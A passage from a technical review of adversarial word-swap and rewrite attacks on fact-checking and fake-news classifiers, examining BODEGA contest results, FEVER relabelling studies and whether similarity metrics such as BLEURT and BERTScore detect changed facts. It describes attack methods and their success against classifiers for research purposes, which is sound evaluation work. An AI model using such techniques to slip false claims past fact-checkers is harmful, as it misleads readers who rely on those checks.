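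With 100 judged pairs per team, OpenFact's 11% could plausibly be from 6% to 19%, and TextTrojaners' 7% could be from 3% to 14%. The order of the three word-swapping teams is therefore uncertain, as is the order of MMU_NLP and TurQUaz. But sampling error can't explain the gap between 14% and 50%.

The two factors may also cover slightly different attacks. The overview describes all the judged texts as successes against the specially trained classifier, but Fazla and colleagues report that only 96% of theirs were. The effect is small for TextTrojaners, because even if the four unsuccessful texts were all among the seven that preserved the meaning, the share would only fall from 7% to 3%.

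The attack success rate also includes texts that the classifier had labelled wrongly before the attack. Altering such a text can preserve its meaning and still change the classifier's answer from wrong to right, which few people would call a failure.

Finally, each team submitted one altered version of each text, chosen without any human check of meaning. The figures show only how many of these versions were valid, so a text with an invalid version may still have had a valid word swap that the attack passed over or never tried.

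### Tweets

The contest has no valid success rate for tweets because the judges saw none. Herel and colleagues altered tweets from collections about offensive language and hate speech, where the main point is seldom factual. The best human evidence on altered news tweets is BODEGA's set of 20 rumour threads.

Rumour threads are harder to attack than claims. BERT-Attack succeeded on 62% of the threads and 83% of the fact-checking texts, averaged over BODEGA's four classifiers. Przybyła and colleagues suggest that each post in a thread carries some sign of credibility, so an attack has to make many changes. Language models trained on well-formed text may also struggle with the language of Twitter.

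The contest results fit the first explanation. Against the specially trained classifier, OpenFact succeeded on 71% of the threads and TextTrojaners on 87%. Their successful versions had character similarities of 0.93 and 0.84 to the originals, compared with 0.97 for both teams on fact-checking texts. That amounts to roughly 80 to 180 changed characters in a thread of average length, compared with eight in a fact-checking text.

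With that many changes, little may remain of the original tweet. Fazla and colleagues print a tweet that quotes Voltaire, "Fanaticism is a monster that pretends to be the child of religion", with the hashtag #JeSuisCharlie. The altered version no longer contains "Fanaticism" and has the word "advertisement" twice at the end of the sentence. Readers would see at once that something was wrong, which makes this text less misleading than a fluent tweet with a false detail.

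The COVID-19 tweets are the closest to the constructed tweet about the hikers. The classifier has to decide whether each tweet supports a particular false claim, and the two leading teams changed its answer on 99% and 100% of the tweets. One of the false claims is that N95 masks block few, if any, COVID-19 particles. A tweet that supports it says the virus is about 120 nanometres in diameter and that N95 masks "can't filter this particle size".

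In an invented example, changing 120 to 140 would alter a fact, but the tweet would still support the false claim. Another invented swap, from "can't" to "can", would make the sentence contradict the claim and would probably change the correct label too.

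## If the swap changes what is true, is the classifier wrong to change its answer?

A classifier that checks claims against evidence is not wrong to change its answer when the swap changes what is true. In the BODEGA example about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, the evidence supports the claim when the year is 1986 and refutes it when the year is changed to 1987, so a good fact-checker should change its verdict. An ordinary attack success rate counts that correct answer as an error.

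This happens because the attack compares the new answer with the old label. Let y be the correct label of the original text x, and y* that of the altered text x*. If the classifier f was right about the original, the attack succeeds when f(x*) ≠ y. But f is wrong about the new text only if f(x*) ≠ y*. When a task has two labels and the swap changes the correct one, any answer other than y must be y*, so f is correct whenever the attack succeeds. With a third label, such as "not enough information", the classifier can change its answer and still be wrong.

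A perfect fact-checker would score badly on attack success rate. Faithful rewordings would never change its verdict, so the search would continue until it found a word that changed the facts. If the filters let such words through, the rate could approach 100%. A program that answered "supported" to every claim would have a rate of 0%.

Not every changed fact changes the label, though. Changing the year in a claim about a film's date almost always makes a true claim false, but it usually leaves a false claim false. If the claim had originally said 1988, changing it to 1987 would leave it refuted, and a fact-checker that switched to "supported" would be making a real mistake.

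### One tweet, two classifiers

Suppose a fact-checker reads the tweet about the hikers together with an invented police statement: "All three hikers are alive. We found them north of the fire line." A second classifier sees only the tweet and judges whether it reads like professional news. These are the correct answers:

| Swap | Fact-checker with the statement | Classifier of writing style |
|---|---|---|
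| none | supported | like news |
| police → officers | supported | like news |
| north → south | refuted | like news |
| alive → dead | refuted | like news |
| found → find | supported, after repair | arguably not like news |

The fact-checker should change its answer for "south" and "dead". The style classifier should not, because a false report can be as well written as a true one. If "dead" changes the style classifier's answer, that is an error and should be counted as a success for the attack. The only doubtful swap for this classifier is the ungrammatical one, which changes the facts least.

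Many fake news classifiers fall between these two cases. They use only the text, like the style classifier, but their labels are "real" and "fake". If "real" means true, the swap to "dead" changes the correct label, but the text alone doesn't show what happened to the hikers. If "real" means that the text comes from a reliable outlet, the correct label stays the same. Researchers have to decide which meaning they intend before they can count errors.

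A style classifier that accepts the false tweet has done its own job correctly. It just offers no protection against a well-written false report.

### Giving altered claims new labels

Researchers who study fact verification can deal with this by relabelling the altered claims. Much of their work uses FEVER, a collection of short claims that people wrote from Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. In *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, Thorne and Vlachos (2019) wrote rules that rewrite a claim and change its label where necessary.

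One of the original claims is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". It is false, because D'Antoni produced the film and Peter Yates directed it. One rule only rearranges the sentence, so the label stays "refuted". Another inserts "not", which makes the claim true, so the label becomes "supported". The rules don't change the evidence, so the same Wikipedia passage is enough to check all three versions. A fact-checker that refuted the original claim gets credit on the negated one only if it changes its verdict.

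A fuller study by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, adds a penalty for attacks that produce bad claims. The correctness rate c of an attack is the share of its claims that are grammatical, carry the right label and meet the task's other requirements. The team estimated it by checking about 100 claims per attack. An attack's potency is then

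potency = c × average of (1 − F) over all systems,

where F is a system's score on the attack's claims, from 0 to 1. A system scores on a claim only if it gives the right label and, for supported and refuted claims, also finds the right evidence. Without the factor c, the result is the raw potency.

The team tested six systems. The table leaves out two weaker versions of the learned rules.

| Source of the claims | Raw potency | Correctness rate | Potency |
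|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| Unaltered FEVER claims | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| Learned replacement rules | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| WordNet synonyms and translation | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The last attack is the closest to the word swaps in earlier sections. It replaced nouns and adjectives with WordNet synonyms for any sense of the word, then translated the claim into another language and back, and kept the old label. Many of the resulting claims used synonyms for the wrong sense, and some replaced a name with a pronoun. The attack had the highest raw potency, but after the correction its potency was the lowest, below that of drawing unaltered claims from the collection.

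A program produced the learned rules by looking for replacements that change a model's answer but supposedly not the meaning. Replacing "movie" with "film" worked well. Other rules deleted "only" or changed "a" to "the", which sometimes changed a claim so much that it needed a new label.

Potency probably still overstates how effective the worst attacks are. It multiplies c by the error rate on all of an attack's claims, including the wrongly labelled ones, where a correct answer counts as an error. Suppose the systems failed on 44.79% of the valid WordNet claims, the same rate as for unaltered claims. Valid claims that a system got wrong would then make up 0.34 × 44.79%, or about 15% of the total, instead of 22%. The earlier paper by Thorne and Vlachos avoids this problem by computing the error rate on accepted claims only and then multiplying it by the acceptance rate. The survey *Adversarial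 Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) uses "potency" for the uncorrected figure and "adjusted potency" for the corrected one, which can cause confusion.

Some errors remain after relabelling. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest in which the organisers checked every submitted claim by hand. One team used several methods, including the word-replacement method of Alzantot and colleagues. On the 71 word-replacement claims that passed the check, eight fact-checking systems gave the right label only 29% of the time on average. On 94 claims with reworded dates, such as "4 years before 2005" for "in 2001", the figure was 34%. Guessing among three equally common labels would do about as well. The teams could test samples on the systems before submitting, so these claims may be harder than typical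 rewordings.

### When the search finds "nobody"

*Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) shows how easily a search can change the correct label. The attack adds a word instead of replacing one. It looks for a single word that changes a fact-checker's verdict when placed in front of many different claims.

Of the 18 most effective words, three for each of the six possible changes of verdict, eight were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "neither". The effect was strongest for changes from "supports" to "refutes", where the ten best words cut the fact-checker's F1 score from 0.938 to 0.060 on average. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) But putting a negation word in front of a true claim tends to make it false, so a large part of this drop comes from correct answers that were scored as wrong.

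They then changed the search to also favour words that kept the new claim similar to the old one, as measured by an automatic score. Only one of the 18 best words was now a negation, and F1 for the same change of verdict fell only to 0.702. Across all six changes, F1 fell from 0.866 to 0.763, compared with 0.602 under the original search. The results for single words varied a lot, and the similarity score can miss changes in meaning, so some of the remaining drop may also be spurious.

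Atanasova and colleagues also had a language model write complete claims around the words they had found. A second model discarded claims that didn't seem to have the intended label, but people who labelled the remaining claims often disagreed with that label. Even for the words from the improved search, the intended labels matched the human ones with an F1 of only 0.607. When an attack changes claims this freely, people need to assign the new labels.

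### Changing facts on purpose

The same edits that spoil an ordinary attack can test for the opposite problem, a classifier that doesn't react when a text becomes false. In these tests, the researcher deliberately changes a fact, and the classifier should change its answer.

Zhou, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, tried this by hand on Fakebox, a detector that classifies articles mainly by how they are written. They began with real articles that Fakebox labelled "impartial". In one, titled "Is the GOP losing Walmart?", they replaced every "Walmart" in the text with "Apple". The score dropped by 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.6 or higher counts as "impartial". Swapping a sentence's subject and object, so that a gangster shoots a policeman instead of the reverse, didn't change the score.

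These are single cases, and the paper gives no overall rate. Fakebox also gave the right answer by its own standard, since the altered articles were as well written as the originals. Any mistake would be the user's, in reading "impartial" as "true". Fakebox wasn't dependable on unaltered articles either. Of 3,171 real ones, it called 1,477 biased and 1,159 impartial.

Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, ran a more systematic test on two BERT classifiers, neither of which was given any evidence. One was trained on LIAR, a collection of politicians' statements whose truthfulness ratings the team merged into "real" and "fake". The other was trained on news articles about the 2016 US election, from a dataset on the data science website Kaggle.

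They made three kinds of change:

- **Negation.** A script inserted or removed "not" after verbs such as "is" and "should". One headline about the source of hacked emails went from "is not Russia" to "is Russia".
- **Party reversal.** They replaced a politician's name with a random one from the other party, so that Sarah Sanders instead of John Kerry rejected suggestions of US involvement in a coup. They used only true statements that the new name would make false.
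- **Intensity.** They deleted adverbs such as "totally" and "absolutely" from fake statements, which should stay fake.

The last two columns give the share of texts on which each classifier changed its answer.

| Change | Should the answer change? | LIAR | Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | yes | 15.5% | 0.3% |
| Party reversal | yes | 20.0% | 4.0% |
| Intensity | no | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The classifiers did well only on the test where the correct response is to leave the answer unchanged. Flores and Hao acknowledge that the classifiers may not respond to edits of this kind at all.

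The Kaggle result is more informative than the LIAR result. The Kaggle classifier was right about 98.8% of unaltered texts, but its answers rarely changed when the claims did, so it must have relied mostly on something other than the claims. The LIAR classifier changed its answers more often, but it was only 57.5% accurate with two classes, and some of those changes may be little more than noise. The negation test is also rough, because the script misses some sentences and a long article can keep most of its content after a few edits. To pass the party test without evidence, a classifier would have to have learned who said what.

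In *SALSA*, Raj, Mukherjee and colleagues used the same negation and intensity edits but scored them as ordinary attacks. When their classifier called a negated real article "fake", they counted the answer as an error, whereas Flores and Hao would have counted it as correct. On one news collection, negation changed the answer for 31.14% of the real articles that the classifier had originally got right, and deleting adverbs changed it for 31.30%. A classifier that follows the meaning should respond very differently to these two edits, so the nearly equal rates suggest that this one was reacting to something else. Some of its answers on negated articles may have been correct only by accident.

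### Two opposite failures

A classifier is over-sensitive if it changes its answer when only the wording has changed, and insensitive if it keeps its answer when the correct answer has changed. With the police statement as evidence, a fact-checker that rejects the tweet because of "officers" is over-sensitive, and one that still accepts it with "dead" is insensitive. *Balanced Adversarial Training* calls test cases for the first error fickle and those for the second obstinate.

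A lexical substitution attack can only reveal over-sensitivity, because it keeps searching until the answer changes. Finding insensitivity requires small edits that change the correct label, such as the negations in the FEVER claims. The two versions of the *Bullitt* claim differ by one word and have opposite labels, so a system that ignores "not" must get one of them wrong. Thorne and colleagues found that accuracy fell more on negated claims than on reworded ones for all but one of the systems they examined. They suggest that the systems rely too much on how many words the claim and the evidence share.

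Adversarial training, a common defence against attacks, could make this worse. It adds altered texts to the training data with their original labels, to teach the classifier to ignore harmless changes. If a swap changes the year to 1987 and the text keeps the label "supported", the classifier learns to ignore years.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* tested whether resistance to synonyms comes at the expense of attention to opposites. The main experiment used MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One defence, SAFER, randomly replaces words with supposed synonyms during training. Another, A2T, is a more conventional form of adversarial training. The team then attacked each model with synonyms and, separately, with one WordNet antonym per pair. These are the results for BERT:

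| Training | Synonyms changed the answer | Antonym left the answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training a model to ignore synonym swaps can make it miss more changes in meaning, but it doesn't always. SAFER made BERT much less sensitive to synonyms but somewhat more likely to miss an antonym. It had a larger effect on RoBERTa's share of missed antonyms, which rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. A2T didn't make BERT miss more antonyms here, and on a set of paired questions it reduced the share missed from 44.9% to 36.3%. In tests with negation instead of antonyms, SAFER made models worse on the paired questions but not clearly worse on MNLI.

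The balanced method trains on both kinds of edit. In its better version, it adds the penalty

max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a)),

where s is the sentence with synonyms, a is the sentence with an antonym, d is the distance between the model's internal representations of two sentences, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by at least m. This resembles counter-fitting, applied to whole sentences instead of single words. It reduced both failures compared with ordinary training and left accuracy on unaltered pairs about the same, although SAFER and A2T still resisted synonyms better.

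The word lists behind these figures have familiar weaknesses. SAFER took its synonyms from close neighbours in GloVe. Without counter-fitting, some of these "synonyms" would have been opposites or sister terms, and the model would have learned directly to ignore changes of meaning.

The antonym test has the reverse problem, since an antonym doesn't always change the correct answer. In the paper's example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" is paired with a sentence about doing outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the second sentence follows, so a model that keeps its answer is right, but the test would count this as a failure.

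### Recent fact-checkers

Fact-checkers now seem to withstand simple attacks fairly well, at least on FEVER. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), standard attacks lowered the accuracy of three fact-checkers by at most 10 percentage points when the fact-checkers had evidence, and by at most 9 when they saw only the claim. If some of the altered claims deserved new labels, the real loss would be smaller.

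*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined that possibility directly, although with rewritten claims instead of single swaps. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, saw the evidence and rewrote each of 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways. The team then tested two fact-checkers, one built on the language model Gemma-7B and one on BERT, each using only claims it had originally refuted.

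One claim dates the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, while the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B was supposed to disguise the false date, but its rewrite changed it to 2007 and added a rumour that filming took place in 2005. The fact-checker no longer refuted the claim, and an ordinary count would record this as a successful attack even though the false date was gone.

The paper therefore also reports a kind of valid success rate, in which an automatic check instead of a reader decides whether the rewrite still contains the original false claim. When Mistral-7B was used to hide the falsehood by leaving details out, 78.40% of its rewrites (294 of 375) got past the Gemma-7B fact-checker, but only 0.27% (one rewrite) did so with the original claim intact.

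The rewrites most similar to word swaps used different vocabulary or a conversational style. After some successes were discarded, the success rate of these rewrites against Gemma-7B fell from 17.07% to 2.40% for GPT-4.1 and from 40.53% to 4.80% for Mistral-7B. In more than 80% of the discarded successes from either model, the rewrite had replaced false content with information from the evidence.

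Other successes were genuine. When GPT-4.1 made the claims more complicated, for example by adding statements or reasoning about dates, it got past the BERT fact-checker 57.10% of the time, or 51.66% after the check. The same method worked on Gemma-7B only 7.47% of the time after the check. Gemma-7B is a small model from 2024, so these figures may not apply to newer fact-checkers.

The automatic check matched human judgments on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. It wrongly accepted more rewrites than it wrongly rejected, so the valid rates may be slightly too high. A discarded success can still be a fact-checker error. For example, the rewrite about *Reign Over Me* contains a rumour that the evidence doesn't support, so a fact-checker that accepted the whole text would be wrong. Cen and colleagues discard such rewrites without giving them new labels, so their figures don't separate these errors from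 correct answers. They also don't count the opposite failure, in which a rewrite corrects the claim but the fact-checker still refutes it.

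## Can similarity scores tell a synonym from a reversal?

Having people judge every altered text is slow and expensive, so most researchers use automatic scores to measure how similar the finished texts are to the originals. These scores are poor at distinguishing a synonym from a reversal when the two texts differ by only a word or two. The simplest ones compare letters or words and ignore meaning. Newer ones use language models and are closer to human ratings of translations. But in the 2024 contest, the team that preserved meaning least often had a higher average on one of these newer scores, BLEURT, than a team that nearly always preserved it.

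### Comparing letters and words

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. A program can find it by filling in a table, where D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one text and the first j characters of the other:

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

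The first two options delete or insert a character. The third keeps a character if the two match (c = 0) and replaces it if they don't (c = 1). To get a similarity between 0 and 1, Przybyła and colleagues divide the distance by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1.

Turning "north" into "south" takes two letter replacements, n to s and r to u. The tweet about the hikers has 60 characters, so the altered version has a character similarity of 1 − 2/60, or 0.97.

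Other scores count shared pieces of text. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) describes BLEU as the most common machine translation metric. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the share of runs in the new text that also occur in the original, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares.

A metric called chrF does something similar with short strings of characters. Let P be the share of the altered text's strings that occur in the original, and R the share of the original's strings that occur in the altered text, both averaged over lengths from one to six characters. The usual version, which gives R more weight, is

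chrF = 5PR / (4P + R).

These are the scores for the four variants of the tweet. The BLEU figures ignore punctuation and the chrF figures ignore spaces.

| Swap | Character edits | Character similarity | Words unchanged | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police → officers (near-synonym) | 5 | 0.92 | 10 of 11 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| north → south (changed place) | 2 | 0.97 | 10 of 11 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
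| alive → dead (reversal) | 5 | 0.92 | 10 of 11 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| found → find (ungrammatical) | 2 | 0.97 | 10 of 11 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Character similarity doesn't distinguish the near-synonym from the reversal, and it scores the variant with the wrong place higher than both. chrF gives the near-synonym the lowest score because "officers" is a long word that shares few character sequences with "police". Counting unchanged words gives all four variants the same score.

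BLEU seems to do better only because of where the words are. "Police" is the second-last word, so replacing it breaks fewer runs of three or four words than replacing a word in the middle. Changing "police" to "rumours" would also score 0.81, although the report would lose its source.

String scores correlate with human judgment to some extent across many texts. Michel and colleagues collected human ratings for 900 French sentences in which attacks had altered one to three words. The correlation with these ratings was 0.586 for chrF, 0.415 for BLEU and 0.440 for METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems. On 1,200 pairs of English translations, the difference between chrF (0.497) and METEOR (0.478) was not statistically significant.

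For French sentences with only one altered word, chrF's correlation with the ratings was 0.486, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in ratings. The overall correlation was higher, perhaps partly because three bad swaps lower both the score and the rating more than one does.

Michel and colleagues also report that 90% of the French pairs that people considered essentially equal in meaning had a chrF above 0.78. All four variants of the tweet, including the reversal, score above 0.78.

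### What one digit costs

The attack changed 1986 to 1987 in the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*. The claim has 48 characters, so replacing one digit gives a character similarity of 1 − 1/48, or 0.98. The full text, which also includes the evidence, is about 260 characters long, so its similarity is above 0.99.

The harmless change in BODEGA's invented headline takes more edits. Turning "approaching" into "coming" takes seven in a text of 67 characters, for a similarity of 0.90. Levenshtein distance gives every character the same weight, so the number of edits depends on how many letters the two words share. "Million" and "billion" differ by one letter, and a false number can be one digit away from the true one, while synonyms are often spelled very differently.

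In Czech, a two-letter prefix can reverse a statement. In an example from *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025), "Jan chodí do práce" means "Jan goes to work", and changing the verb to "nechodí" makes it "Jan doesn't go to work". According to the paper, metrics based on language models should rate the two sentences as similar, though it doesn't report their scores. The character similarity is 0.90, the same as for the harmless headline.

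Przybyła and colleagues include character similarity in their benchmark because some attacks replace letters with look-alikes, such as "call" with "ca||", and a small edit distance suggests that a reader may not notice. That is reasonable for disguised spellings, but when an attack swaps real words or numbers, a false year also scores high if it looks almost like the true one.

### Comparing words in context

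BERTScore, the metric that Zhang and colleagues introduced, compares vectors instead of spellings. A language model such as BERT gives each word or part of a word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. The program matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other and averages the cosines:

R = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, x*ⱼ)

Here x is the original, x* is the altered text and |x| is the number of words or word parts in x. Matching in the other direction gives P, and the final score is 2PR/(P + R).

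Because the vectors depend on context, BERTScore can in principle distinguish the senses of a word, which a standard table of word vectors can't. But most of the words in an altered tweet still match themselves. Suppose that the ten unchanged words match perfectly and ignore punctuation. Then

R = (10 + c)/11,

where c is the cosine between the replaced word and its best match in the new tweet. If c is between 0 and 1, R is between 0.91 and 1. The whole difference between "officers" and "dead" has to fit into that range. It also depends on vectors from a model trained to fill gaps in sentences, where "alive" and "dead" fit equally well.

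The metric can optionally give rare words more weight. A changed content word then counts for more than a changed "the", but this would be true of a good synonym as well as an opposite.

In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on changed numbers. They took 9,227 sentences from company filings, financial news and social media, and made versions that differed only in a number. In one example, a reported revenue increase of 2% becomes 20%, and the two sentences have a BERTScore of 0.97.

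That figure means little by itself, because unadjusted BERTScores cover a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them with the average score b of randomly paired sentences:

rescaled score = (score − b)/(1 − b)

If b were 0.80, for example, a score of 0.97 would become 0.85. Rescaling doesn't change the order of scores, so the test is whether pairs closer in meaning score higher than more distant ones.

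The results were mixed. When Huang and colleagues compared versions of the same sentence, BERTScore rated the version with the closest number above the one with the most distant number in 92% of cases for random changes and 83% for changes that followed fixed rules, such as adding a decimal or shifting a date. When the changed numbers were in different sentences, it scored the smaller change higher in 67% of cases for random changes and 48% for rule-based ones. Guessing would be right about half the time. A version of BERT with extra training on financial documents did about as well as BERTScore.

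The comparison between different sentences may be too strict because it measures changes in absolute terms. It counts going from 1,000 to 1,010 as a bigger change than going from 2 to 8, but a metric that scores the second change as bigger isn't obviously wrong.

The scores in one of Huang and colleagues' examples are harder to defend. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.9764 against the same sentence with 40%, but only 0.9639 against the version with 3.56%. They attribute this to how BERT splits text. It breaks 3.56 into "3", "." and "56", while 4 and 40 are single pieces that share a digit.

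Even a perfect result on this test would not be enough for news claims. The test rewards a metric for treating small changes in a number as small, but changing 1986 to 1987 makes a true claim false, just as changing it to 1997 does. The test also contains few faithful rewordings, apart from conversions such as "1 week" to "7 days", so it can't show whether BERTScore would score a good synonym higher than a wrong number.

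Other researchers have found that BERTScore can be too generous in general. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) studies programs that try to reconstruct language from brain recordings. Fixed sentences produced without the recordings still received substantial BERTScores, although nearly every word was wrong. The paper adds that such metrics can penalise a reversed negation too lightly, but it doesn't test this separately.

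### Learning from human ratings

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) trains a model to predict the rating a person would give. BERT takes the two sentences as a single input and produces a vector v for the pair, which a final layer turns into a score, Wv + b. Training adjusts BERT, W and b to reduce the squared difference between the scores and human ratings of translations.

Some of the training sets had only a few thousand ratings, so the team first trained the model on about 6.5 million artificial pairs. They made these from 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by hiding words and letting BERT fill the gaps, translating passages into another language and back, or deleting words at random. The model then learned to predict several properties of each pair, including its BLEU score, its BERTScore and whether one sentence contradicts the other.

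Some of this training looks well suited to word swaps. Several attacks also find their candidate words by filling gaps with BERT, so the training included many similar substitutions. The model was also trained to predict whether a pair came from gap-filling or from translation, which is more likely to preserve meaning. The contradiction signal may also help it treat "dead" differently from "officers".

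Przybyła and colleagues chose BLEURT for BODEGA partly because its training included a contradiction signal, which they expected to help with small edits that completely change the meaning, such as a negation. But contradiction was only one of several training signals, and its labels came from another classifier. The final stage trained the model to predict ratings of translation quality, where a reversed fact is just one of many possible faults.

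BLEURT predicts those ratings better than the older metrics. On translations into English from a 2017 competition, its average correlation with human ratings was 0.818, compared with 0.768 for the better version of BERTScore and 0.475 for BLEU. Sellam and colleagues also found that BLEURT did better on noisier data from 2018, but by a smaller margin.

These correlations come from texts that vary in many ways, from good translations to bad ones. A metric can separate good translations from bad ones fairly well and still fail to distinguish two fluent sentences that differ only in "alive" and "dead". BODEGA uses a later version, BLEURT-20, whose scores mostly fall between 0 and 1. According to the BLEURT documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms, the scores are noisy, which matters more for a single tweet than for an average over hundreds of texts.

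### The BODEGA score

BODEGA combines these measures into one score for each altered text:

BODEGA score = confusion × BLEURT × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier changed its answer and 0 if it didn't, so a failed attack scores 0 however close its text is to the original. An attack's overall score is the average over all the texts it was used on.

For the TextTrojaners team in the fact-checking task, with the specially trained classifier as the victim, the average values were 1.00, 0.84 and 0.97. Their product is

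1 × 0.84 × 0.97 ≈ 0.81.

The organisers report 0.82. The small difference can come from rounding, or from averaging the scores of individual texts instead of multiplying the averages.

In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues first check whether the altered text changes the classifier's answer, then use its similarity to the original to measure quality, without setting a threshold. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but a text that reverses the claim can still get most of the available points.

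In longer texts, unchanged sentences raise the score further. For most tasks, BODEGA pairs each sentence with its closest counterpart by Levenshtein distance, computes BLEURT for every pair and takes the average. If one sentence out of ten scores 0.5 and the rest score 1, the average is 0.95.

For fact-checking texts, BODEGA scores the claim and the evidence separately and averages the two scores. In an invented example, an altered claim gets a BLEURT of 0.60 and the unchanged evidence gets 1. The text gets 0.80, even though its label depends on whether the claim and the evidence agree. In the manual analysis, one of the 20 fact-checking texts with the highest BODEGA scores contained the false date for *Hannah and Her Sisters*.

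### BLEURT and the contest judges

The contest's BLEURT scores can be compared with the judgments of people who checked whether the meaning had changed. The table gives each team's average scores on fact-checking texts for attacks on the specially trained classifier.

| Team | What it changed | Average BLEURT | Average character similarity | Judges found meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINAI | characters | 0.89 | 0.99 | 99% |
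| TextTrojaners | words | 0.84 | 0.97 | 7% |
| OpenFact | words | 0.82 | 0.97 | 11% |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 0.78 | 0.96 | 96% |
| TurQUaz | characters | 0.75 | 0.94 | 62% |
| Palöri | words | 0.68 | 0.97 | 14% |

The comparison is only fair if the averages and the judgments cover the same kind of text. The averages seem to leave out failed attacks, although Przybyła and colleagues describe them in the contest overview as covering the dataset, which could include failures. SINAI's average BLEURT was above 0.50, which would have been impossible if failures had counted as 0, because half of its attacks failed.

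The published similarity averages appear to cover only successful attacks, the same group from which the organisers drew the 100 pairs per team for the judges. SINAI's averages are 0.89 for BLEURT and 0.99 for character similarity. Multiplying them by its success rate of 0.50 gives 0.44, the BODEGA score the organisers report. If the averages had also included failed attacks, counted as unchanged texts with a similarity of 1, SINAI's successful texts would have averaged only 0.78 for BLEURT and 0.98 for character similarity, and its BODEGA score would have been about 0.38.

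BLEURT scores are consistent with the judges' assessments for SINAI but not for most of the other teams. The rank correlation between average BLEURT and the share of preserved meanings is only 0.09, although six teams are too few for a reliable estimate. The mismatch is clearest when comparing TextTrojaners with MMU_NLP. TextTrojaners' BLEURT score is 0.06 higher, but the judges found the meaning preserved in 7% of its texts, compared with 96% of MMU_NLP's.

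Part of the mismatch may come from comparing different kinds of edit. A reader can recognise a word with a strange letter in it, but BLEURT may split it into unfamiliar pieces. That would lower the scores of MMU_NLP and TurQUaz even when the claim is intact. This difference in edits can't explain why the texts of TextTrojaners and OpenFact, which contain ordinary words, scored above 0.80 when nearly all of them had lost their meaning.

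Both teams had also used automatic similarity scores to choose their texts or methods. Choosing the highest score favours texts that the metric overrates, so a metric may look worse in a contest than it would on texts chosen without it.

Team averages also can't show how well BLEURT ranks individual texts. Within one team's output, BLEURT might still score synonyms higher than false dates. Testing that would require the BLEURT score and the judges' verdict for each pair. Even a good result wouldn't solve the problem of comparing attacks, which is what the contest used the score for.

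The contest's tweets have no matching set of human judgments, and BLEURT scores are harder to interpret for them. In BODEGA's experiments, BERT-Attack's successful texts had an average BLEURT score of 0.72 on fact-checking but only 0.42 on rumour threads, although character similarity was almost the same (0.95 and 0.94). The lower score could mean that more of the meaning had changed, and the manual analysis did find more large changes in rumour threads than anywhere else. But Przybyła and colleagues warn that Twitter's irregular language also makes BLEURT less reliable, so a low score on a tweet isn't good evidence of a changed fact either.

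### Would different weights help?

Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that measuring changes in meaning is still an open problem. They tried BERTScore and another type of model that compares two sentences directly, but found no decisive evidence that any option was best. They suggest weighting the parts of the BODEGA score differently for each type of text. To set the weights, researchers would need to ask people which changes they find acceptable in, for example, a news article or a rumour thread.

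Calibration could help where BLEURT and character similarity disagree. Character similarity might need more weight for an attack that replaces letters with look-alikes, and less for a faithful paraphrase. But calibration can't correct the contest's ranking of TextTrojaners above MMU_NLP on fact-checking texts. TextTrojaners has the higher average on both measures and the higher attack success rate, so any weighted average that rewards all three will rank it above MMU_NLP.

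Przybyła and colleagues also propose that the same change should count for more in some kinds of text than in others. This is more promising for claims, where a wrong year should count for more than a clumsy synonym. But the scoring method would first have to identify the year as a fact and detect that it had changed, and neither edit distance nor a general similarity rating does that reliably.

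## Do entailment models, fact comparison and language-model judges do better?

Entailment models are clearly better than similarity scores at spotting planted errors in names, numbers and negations. Comparing names and numbers directly catches a false date but misses a swap of "dead" for "alive". Language models used as judges give ratings fairly close to human ratings on average, but they often accept small changes of fact.

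### Entailment in both directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether, if one sentence is true, a second must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). An entailment model is a classifier that assigns these labels.

In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected 570,152 labelled pairs for SNLI. They showed people a photo's caption and asked them to write one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.

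An altered text keeps its meaning if it and the original entail each other. Testing only one direction can miss a change in meaning. For example, BERT-Attack's change from "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies" would pass a test that only checked whether the new sentence entails the old one.

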